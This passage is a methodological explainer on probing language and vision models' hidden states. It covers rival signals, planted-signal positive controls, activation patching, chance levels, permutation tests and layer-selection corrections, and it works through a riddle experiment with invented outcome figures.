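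Han and colleagues cannot say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the reader all changed together. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at layer 19, so the change of model is probably not the whole explanation. Experimenters therefore have to train probes for both signals, because they can't assume that either one dominates in a new setting.

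Researchers also have to check the chance level for the next option letter a model mentions. It can be wrong even when the correct answers are balanced, because models tend to discuss options in order, which makes some letters more likely to come next. In a run with another reasoning model, the uniform level was 33.3 per cent, but a probe with shuffled labels scored 42.6 per cent. Han and colleagues did not count that run as evidence, although the gap was still 0.332 with the shuffled score as the baseline.

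In the riddle experiment, the answer may be the first city the network writes after the riddle, so a probe that predicts the answer may only be detecting the next word. To separate the two, the experimenter can ask the network to name one city that does not fit before it gives its answer. If the state at the end of the riddle then predicts only the rejected city, the probe detects the next word. The chance level is 1/12 for the answer and 1/11 for the rejected city.

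### Correct answers that come later

The rival signal may also be one the experimenter has not thought to measure. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on a logic question, before the model had stated any answer, to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758.

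Question difficulty could explain that figure, as Bulut's analysis showed for other probes. Kirin therefore paired a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. On a second set of questions, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. This rules out difficulty as the only source of the signal.

A later check found that the wrong answer appeared earlier in the text than the correct one in 185 of the 237 available pairs. The probe was correct on 76 per cent of these pairs but only 52 per cent of the remaining 52 pairs. Its overall score was 71 per cent, while a rule that always preferred the later answer would have scored 78 per cent. The probe may therefore have been reading signs that the model was about to answer quickly.

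A signal of haste could still help predict errors, particularly if haste causes them, but finding one is different from finding a state that tracks whether the reasoning is sound. Fifty-two pairs are too few to rule out a modest signal of correctness unrelated to timing. A simple classifier given the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe, so the signs of haste are at least partly visible in the text.

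Experimenters who foresee a rival signal can build a control for it, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with their within-position control. All 50 of their probes outperformed that control in the layers they focused on.

### Positive controls and planted signals

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, list three possible reasons for a score at chance, of which only the first concerns the network: the state lacks the information, the probe is too weak to extract it, or there are too few readings for the effect to show.

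Their own experiment illustrates the third. They probed a vision network for how fast a drone was approaching or receding, and the best correlation from their multi-feature probes was 0.08. With their data, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation only if it was about 0.60 or higher. The result is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the information.

A positive control can show that a score near chance is uninformative, as it did for Sion's first run. If the states contain nothing suitable for such a test, the experimenter can add a signal. Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's embedding to each DecisionDepth state, at full strength and at two lower strengths, and retrained the probe for the final answer each time.

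| Planted dose | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| One tenth | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| About one thirtieth | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| Chance level | 18.6% | 19.2% |

The probe could detect a tenth of the full dose in both models. Qwen's real score is lower than its score with a thirtieth of the dose, so any natural signal of the same form is probably weaker than a thirtieth of the dose. Llama's real score is between its scores with a thirtieth and a tenth of the dose. Qwen's score for the next mention, 96.6 per cent, is about what the full dose produces.

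A probe's sensitivity on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. When Han and colleagues used Qwen and the same kind of probe on a public set of logic puzzles, the probe scored 87.9 per cent at the full dose but only 17.7 per cent at a tenth of it, with chance at 17.3 per cent. The real score of 16.6 per cent therefore rules out only a strong signal. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports reliable detection only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the measured one, and makes no claim about weaker signals.

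It helps to run the positive control before looking at the real result. Han and colleagues did this when they tested whether the end of an MMLU prompt already contained the model's answer. Their first probe used embeddings of the answer texts, which were too similar to one another, and it missed the signal they had planted as a control. They recorded that attempt as uninformative. Their second probe used a fixed code for each of the four option positions and recovered a tenth of the planted dose 88.2 per cent of the time. They then scored the real states and got 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for always choosing the most common position.

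A positive control is also weak if a broken instrument could pass it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates the exponent at which a model's loss grows along a given direction. Its main result was an exponent of 2 everywhere, which an estimator stuck at 2 would also have produced. The researchers therefore tested the estimator on two planted directions, one with an exponent of 2 and the other with 4, and it returned 2.00 and 4.00.

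When a reader answers in words, the control has to cover every step from the state to the report. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva studied received the secret word but often failed to output it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report changes that experimenters make to their activations. It checks with a linear probe that each change leaves a readable trace, and checks with a model trained to report such changes that the rest of the procedure would register a correct report.

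### The planted direction

Detecting a planted signal shows only that a probe can find information stored the way the experimenter stored it. Su and Zhang showed this by planting two kinds of signal. At least as often as predicted, their test detected signals aligned with the direction it could read, but it missed signals at right angles to that direction. Qwen might represent a settled answer in a direction unrelated to the candidate's embedding, in which case Han and colleagues' probe could pass its positive control and still miss the answer.

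The choice of score can also hide information. In an example adapted from Su and Zhang, a number is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the state holds only its square. Knowing the state narrows the possibilities from four to two, which is one bit of information about the number. But the two remaining values are equally likely and differ only in sign, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is always zero. An experimenter who measured only squared error would therefore find no improvement over a constant guess.

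### A probe that did not train

A positive control doesn't make a probe's readings informative if the probe never learned its task. To find out why the order of the two signals had reversed, Han and colleagues tried to use the full-context reader from the MMLU experiment on DecisionDepth. With Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of the 12 probes for the next mention. With Qwen3-8B, the loss of some probes rose over training. The final losses were between 1.80 and 1.91, while assigning equal probability to every candidate would give about 1.79.

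If they had computed accuracies for these runs, the results would probably have been near chance, as if the information were absent. But a simpler probe had read the next mention from Qwen3.5-4B's states on the same task 96.6 per cent of the time, though with thinking turned off and at selected positions. They reported no accuracies for these runs and attributed the failure to the reader, its training or the labels.

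The training loss distinguishes this case from memorisation. In another test, Han and colleagues trained four readers of increasing size to predict the final answer from states before the reasoning began. Training accuracy rose from 30.0 per cent in the smallest reader to 95.9 per cent in the largest, but accuracy on new problems stayed between 15.7 and 19.3 per cent, around the chance level of 17.6 per cent. Since these readers had trained successfully and making them larger did not help, the result is some evidence against a readable signal at that position, at least for readers of these kinds.

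### Syntax probes and syntactic behaviour

Even when a probe finds the intended information, the network may not use it. One indirect test is whether networks with better probe scores perform better on tasks that should need the information. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran this test for syntax on 32 open models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*.

Three kinds of probe were trained to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. One of them, the structural probe, maps the words' states to points whose squared distances match the number of links between the words in the tree. Its score is the share of links it recovers. Behaviour was measured with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability.

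None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models (adjusted R² = 0.049). The link was significant for only one of thirteen groups of phenomena, the agreement of words like *herself* with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained only on similarity of meaning between words predicted performance on a different grammatical test.

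They also looked at individual sentences. A model should need the link between verb and subject to choose between *is* and *are*. But on three of four difficult test sets, the structural probe's success in finding the critical link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models. The figures would be similar if the two successes were unrelated. If a probe finds 70 per cent of the links and a model independently gets 60 per cent of the pairs right, both succeed or both fail in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 per cent of cases.

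These results are a good reason not to use a syntax probe's score to predict how well a model handles grammar, but they are weaker evidence that models ignore the trees. The models might all use their trees and still differ in vocabulary or training data, or they might use a form of syntax that these probes do not measure. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the states, so they could not separate these possibilities.

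### What an intervention adds

Su and Zhang give a minimal example of unused information that a probe can still read. The state holds two independent numbers, and the output depends only on the sign of the second. A probe can read the first number perfectly, but an intervention that changes it never affects the output.

One common intervention is *activation patching*. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer trained to count objects. They ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed. They then copied the state at one location and layer from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the network finish. If the count changes from one to two, the copied state influenced it.

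In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the states at the objects' locations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those states had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet patching changed the count. This happened even at the location of the object present in both images, so its state must have contained something about the rest of the scene. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, using one network. With three or four objects, patching often changed the count without restoring the full number.

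Language models can also use information that probes and lenses fail to decode. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which two lenses and a probe all failed to decode the answer in some combinations of task and model. In 5 of 72 combinations, adding a vector to the hidden states could still steer the output.

Patching replaces everything in a state, so a change in the output doesn't show that the property the probe reads was responsible. Han and colleagues had this problem when they swapped states within a DecisionDepth solution. Inserting the state from just before another candidate's mention made the model name that candidate next in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent for a state from a random position. This effect was almost guaranteed, because a whole state taken just before a name has to contain what the model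 needs to write that name. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases.

A narrower intervention removes only selected parts of the state. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down what a truthfulness probe reads in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of many simpler features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, then by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

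Removing features from both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. The figure was 6 per cent for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 per cent for random features. Ranking features on half the data and testing them on the other half brought the first two figures closer together, to 12.2 and 8.5 per cent. So the features that only the probe weighted heavily had some effect on the answer, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

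Interventions also need positive controls. Han and colleagues tried to steer the model by pushing its states in the direction their probe associated with a different candidate. As a check, they applied the push at the point where the model writes its answer, which should have had an effect. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction and found no consistent improvement in the model's answers, but this could also reflect the methods rather than the signal.

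The experimenter could follow each riddle with the question "What language do people speak there?" and replace the state at the end of the Venice riddle with the one from the Paris riddle. If the network uses the city held in that state, its answer should change from Italian to French. A state from a second Venice riddle should leave the answer unchanged. If the Paris state also leaves it unchanged, the network may have drawn on the riddle's earlier tokens, and the experimenter would have to replace the states at those positions too before concluding that the network doesn't use the city.

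## How many readings are needed, and a complete design with numbers

A chance level is an average over many runs, and a single run can score well above it. On twelve riddles with a chance level of one correct answer, a reader that ignores the state might get three correct by luck. A balanced answer set gives every way of guessing the same average, but the spread around that average depends on how the reader guesses.

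### The spread of scores on twelve riddles

A reader that names the same city every time gets exactly one hit in every run. If it draws a city at random for each riddle, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution with variance 12 × 1/12 × 11/12, or 0.92. If it puts the twelve cities in random order and uses each once, the variance is exactly 1.

Using each city once is a version of a very old problem. O'Neill (2021), in *A generalised matching distribution for the problem of coincidences*, traces it to Montmort's writings of 1708 and 1713 on a game in which a dealer turns over thirteen shuffled cards and pays the players if any card comes up in its proper place. With *N* items, the probability of exactly *k* hits is

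P(*k*) = (1/*k*!) · (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/(*N* − *k*)!)

The sum in brackets quickly approaches 1/*e*, so the distribution is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1. O'Neill finds that its shape barely changes once *N* is above six.

| Hits out of twelve | Same city every time | Independent random guesses | Each city once, in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
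| 1 | 100% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The two kinds of random guessing differ more at higher scores. Seven or more hits, the result in the running example, happen about once in 66,000 runs with independent guesses but once in 12,000 when the reader uses each city once. Luck is an implausible explanation for seven hits in either case. Three hits could plausibly be luck, because random guessing produces three or more in 7 to 8 per cent of runs.

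A binomial test does not suit a control whose state never changes. A deterministic reader must get exactly ten hits from such a state over ten sets of twelve riddles. Fourteen hits would pass a binomial test, with a *p*-value of 0.13, but would mean that something other than the state had changed between readings.

If the reader samples its answers, even this control varies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends scoring the probability a model gives to the right answer, when it is available, instead of a sampled answer. With a constant state, these probabilities average exactly 1/12 over the twelve riddles, so the control no longer varies. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the expected score, from 2/3 to 3/4 in one of his examples. An experimenter who turns sampling off for the control should therefore turn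 it off for the main reading too.

### More blocks or a longer list

To get 120 readings, the experimenter could write ten riddles about each of twelve cities or one riddle about each of 120 cities. The longer list looks better at first, because a guesser still expects only one hit, with a standard deviation of about 1. O'Neill's model assumes that a reader knows each answer with a fixed probability and assigns the remaining answers at random. If that probability is a tenth, the model predicts about 13 hits on the long list, compared with one from guessing alone. With ten blocks of twelve riddles, it predicts about 22 hits, while guessing alone gives ten, with a standard deviation of about 3.

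The advantage disappears if the state only narrows the choice. Suppose it reveals only which of four continents the city is on, and each continent has a quarter of the cities on either list. On the short list three candidates remain, so the reader should average 40 hits out of 120. On the long list thirty remain, so the average falls to four. Guessing alone gives four or more hits on the long list 1.9 per cent of the time, so the experiment could easily miss the effect.

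*On statistical deficiency* (Nelson, 2020) describes an extreme case of this weakness. Early psychologists tested whether two rankings were related by counting the items with the same rank in both. With 100 items, a standard correlation test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.277, but counting exact matches has only a 5 per cent chance. A weak correlation brings an item's two ranks closer together but doesn't often make them equal, and adding items doesn't help much.

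Short lists repeated in blocks are therefore better for detecting partial information. But the reader in the continent example would score 33 per cent from the continent alone. To show that the state identifies the city, the experimenter should compare the score with 33 per cent or choose all twelve cities from one continent.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the spread from the reader's own answers, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the reader guesses.

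1. Score the reader's answers against the correct ones.
2. Shuffle the correct answers among the items and score the same answers again.
3. Repeat the shuffle *w* times and count the number of times, *b*, that the score is at least as high as the real one.
4. Report *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*w* + 1).

The added ones count the real arrangement, which is also one of the possible shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave them out, which understates *p* by about 1/*w* and can make it exactly zero. For the weak signal in English-like questions, twelve of Lam-Muir's 1,000 shuffles scored at least as well as the real labels, so his *p*-value is 13/1,001, or 0.013. The best shuffle reached 6.58 per cent, compared with the probe's 5.62 on the real labels.

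For a reader that always gives the same answer, shuffling never changes the score, so *p* is 1. For a reader that uses each city once, the shuffles reproduce the last column of the table above.

A trained probe must be retrained for every shuffle, because training adds its own variation. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, trained three common types of classifier on 100 sets of random noise. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy could reach 70 per cent with two classes and 50 per cent with four. Repeating the cross-validation or changing the number of folds made little difference, since neither adds data. They calculate from the binomial distribution that a two-class score from 40 samples must exceed 75 per cent to be significant at the 0.001 level. But they note that binomial *p*-values can be too small after cross-validation, because the folds share training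 data.

Combrisson and Jerbi also decoded brain activity recorded from eight people before a stimulus and found a similar scatter. They recommend this comparison as a sanity check. Brain activity before a stimulus varies from trial to trial, so a score a little above 50 per cent does not indicate a fault. In the riddle control, any score other than ten hits would.

### Shuffling within templates

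A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled arrangements would be as likely as the real one when the state carries no information. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, and unrestricted shuffling violates it when the wording of the question is related to the answer.

In the earlier example with separate questions for capitals, ports and other cities, a reader that names one fixed city for each question gets 30 of 120 readings right without using the state. If the experimenter shuffles the answers across all 120 riddles, the average falls to ten hits and the real score looks highly significant. If the experimenter shuffles only among riddles with the same question, Paris, for example, is still the answer to ten of the forty capital riddles, so the score is 30 after every shuffle and *p* is 1.

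*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) requires the same restriction for studies with known groups, such as families, matched pairs or research sites. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that the experimenter also has to form the groups without looking at the labels.

### Rewording a riddle is not a new reading

Suppose the experimenter writes only twelve riddles and rewords each one nine times. The ten versions of a riddle probably produce similar states, so a reader that gets one version right will tend to get them all right. If it assigns cities to riddles at random, using each city once, it has a 1.9 per cent chance of getting four or more riddles right. Four correct riddles would count as 40 hits out of 120, and a binomial test would give that score a probability of less than one in a trillion.

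Miller measured a milder version of this problem on MGSM, a test that asks 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Allowing for the correlation between versions of a problem gave 1.62 points, about what 700 independent questions would give. His formula adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in a group:

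SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/*n*²) · Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, *s̄* is the overall mean, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The products roughly cancel if scores within groups are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation if its scores are identical.

Resampling should also keep related questions together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, draws whole groups instead of single questions when it estimates uncertainty. A permutation test should give the ten versions of a riddle the same new answer in each shuffle.

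### The best of thirty layers

Experimenters often read every layer and report the best. If thirty layers gave independent results and the reader used each city once in random order, the chance of at least one layer with four or more hits would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)³⁰ ≈ 0.44

Neighbouring layers usually give similar answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be many times 1.9 per cent.

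Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare the best of several attempts with the best of equally many random guessers. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* of *n* items right, the expected best accuracy among *t* independent guessers is

(1/*n*) · Σₖ *k* · [*F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ]

With 100 two-choice questions and ten attempts, this raises the baseline from 50 to 57.5 per cent. Yauney and Mimno applied the stronger baseline to 288 experiments that each reported the best of up to 200 prompts. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22 per cent) it did not beat the stronger baseline.

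For thirty layers and twelve riddles, the formula gives 3.3 hits, or 27 per cent. With 120 riddles it gives 16.6 hits, or 13.8 per cent, so a larger experiment reduces the upward bias from choosing the best layer but does not remove it.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using other riddles. Otherwise, the experimenter can build the choice into the permutation test by scoring all thirty layers after each shuffle, recording only the highest score, and comparing the real best score with the distribution of those maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between layers, which makes the test less strict than treating them as independent. The brain-decoding study *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* used a similar correction based on the maximum accuracy across all its tests.

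### A design with 120 readings

The full experiment has ten blocks of twelve riddles. The experimenter writes ten riddles about each city, each with different clues, and assigns one to each block at random. The wording of the question and the order of the list of cities change between blocks but not within them. Every riddle follows the same prefix, the reader starts a new session each time, and sampling is off.

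Only the state differs between readings within a block, so the pre-input control must produce exactly one hit per block and ten in total. The reader may name a different city in each block, because the wording and list order change.

Chance is 8.3 per cent. For independent guesses, the standard error is √(0.083 × 0.917/120), or 2.5 percentage points. The experimenter sets the threshold for the main reading at 19 hits out of 120, or 15.8 per cent. Independent guessing reaches this threshold 0.5 per cent of the time, and guessing that uses each city once per block reaches it 0.7 per cent of the time.

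With this threshold, the experiment has about an 80 per cent probability of detecting a reader whose true accuracy is ten points above chance. The probability falls to about 25 per cent for a reader only five points above chance, and raising it to 80 per cent would take between 350 and 400 riddles.

The experimenter writes down five rules before the run:

1. The main result comes from one layer, chosen on riddles about other cities. If the experimenter reports the best of thirty layers instead, the threshold is 23 hits.
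2. If any block of the pre-input control has more or fewer than one hit, the run does not count until the experimenter has found the fault.
3. The same reader also receives each riddle as text, without a state. The state reading counts as better only if the 95 per cent interval for the difference lies above zero.
4. For the positive control, the experimenter adds a vector for the right city to the pre-input state, at a strength fixed in advance. If the reader gets fewer than 96 of these 120 right, a low main score has no interpretation.
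5. *p*-values come from 9,999 shuffles within blocks.

Han and colleagues used rules of this type in their study of upcoming words and final answers. They counted the next mention as readable only if it was at least 3 standard errors and 15 points above its chance level, and they required at least 150 items. Their main set of logic puzzles had only 61, so they recorded it as underpowered and moved to a larger set they had named in advance, even though the 95 per cent interval for the gap excluded zero. The 120 riddles would fall below their minimum, though the number needed depends on the size of the effect. The 19-hit threshold is 2.97 standard errors above chance, almost the same as their threshold of 3.

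Rules set in advance also need to allow for no result. Lam-Muir planned to track whether his probe's score rose during training, using only questions the model could not yet answer. At each step, 8.9 per cent of these questions dropped out because the model had learned to answer them, so the set changed along with the ability he wanted to measure. Before recording any states for this test, he checked whether any series of checkpoints kept enough of the same questions for all forty answers. None did, so he reported the measurement as "not cleanly evaluable" instead of drawing a curve.

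### Four invented outcomes

All the figures in this table are invented. They are hits out of 120, and each column shows a different possible outcome of the experiment.

| What the reader receives | All clean | Control above chance | Text reader equal | Everything at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-input state | 10 | 31 | 10 | 10 |
| State at the end of the riddle | 62 | 62 | 62 | 12 |
| Riddle as text, no state | 24 | 24 | 63 | 11 |
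| Planted signal | 108 | 108 | 108 | 13 |

When all the controls are clean, the main score of 62 hits, or 51.7 per cent, is far above both the threshold and the text reader's 20 per cent. Both readings use the same riddles, so the experimenter should compare them riddle by riddle, as Miller recommends. Suppose the reader gets 44 riddles right only from the state and 6 only from the text. The difference is 38 riddles, or 31.7 points, with a standard error of 5.2 points and a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 42 points. The state therefore gives this reader information about the city that it can't get from the riddle. The result doesn't show whether the network uses that information or is just about to write the city's name.

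The experimenter should also count the hits for each city, because the reader could get 62 hits by finding about half the riddles for every city, or by finding nearly all the riddles for six cities and almost none for the other six. In the second case, the data amount to twelve observations, so the standard error for a claim about cities in general is about 14 points instead of 4.6.

If the pre-input control gets 31 hits, the experiment has a fault. No significance test is needed to show this, because the design allows only ten. The experimenter should not subtract 31 from 62 and report the difference, since the fault may have affected the two readings differently. The block counts can help to find the fault. If the early blocks have one hit each and the later ones have five, the reader is probably retaining earlier answers. If every block has about three, the prompt may contain a clue. After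 correcting the fault, the experimenter has to repeat both readings.

If the text reader does as well as the state reader, the main score still shows that the state carries information about the city, but not whether the network or the reader solved the riddle. Suppose the reader answers 12 riddles correctly only from the state and 13 only from the text. The difference is −0.8 points, with an interval from −9 to +7, so the state could give a modest advantage that the experiment is too small to detect. More riddles would narrow the interval, but a better follow-up would use riddles that the reader cannot solve from text, or facts that only the network has learned.

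When everything is at chance, the 13 hits for the planted signal mean that the reader missed a city the experimenter had put into the state. The experimenter therefore can't conclude anything about the network from the 12 hits on the riddles. The text reader's 11 hits suggest that the fault is in the prompt or the scoring, because a competent language model should solve some of the riddles. If the planted signal had produced 108 hits, the 12 would be informative but still compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 17 per cent. The experimenter could then rule out a reader that recognises a quarter of the cities, but not one that recognises a twentieth.

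### What to report

Readers of a paper can correct for a search over layers or prompts only if they know how large it was. Yauney and Mimno examined 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with examples. Three stated that they reported the best score from several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of evaluations. A report on a probing experiment should state:

- the number of candidates, readings, distinct items and templates
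- the chance level, how the experimenter calculated it, and the score of the best state-blind reader
- the hits for every reading and control, with standard errors that allow for related items
- the number of layers, positions, prompts and readers tried, and how the experimenter chose among them
- the groups within which the experimenter shuffled the labels, the number of shuffles, and the average and highest shuffled scores
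- the strength of the planted signal and the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect
- the rules fixed before the run, any later changes, and any tests that gave no usable result
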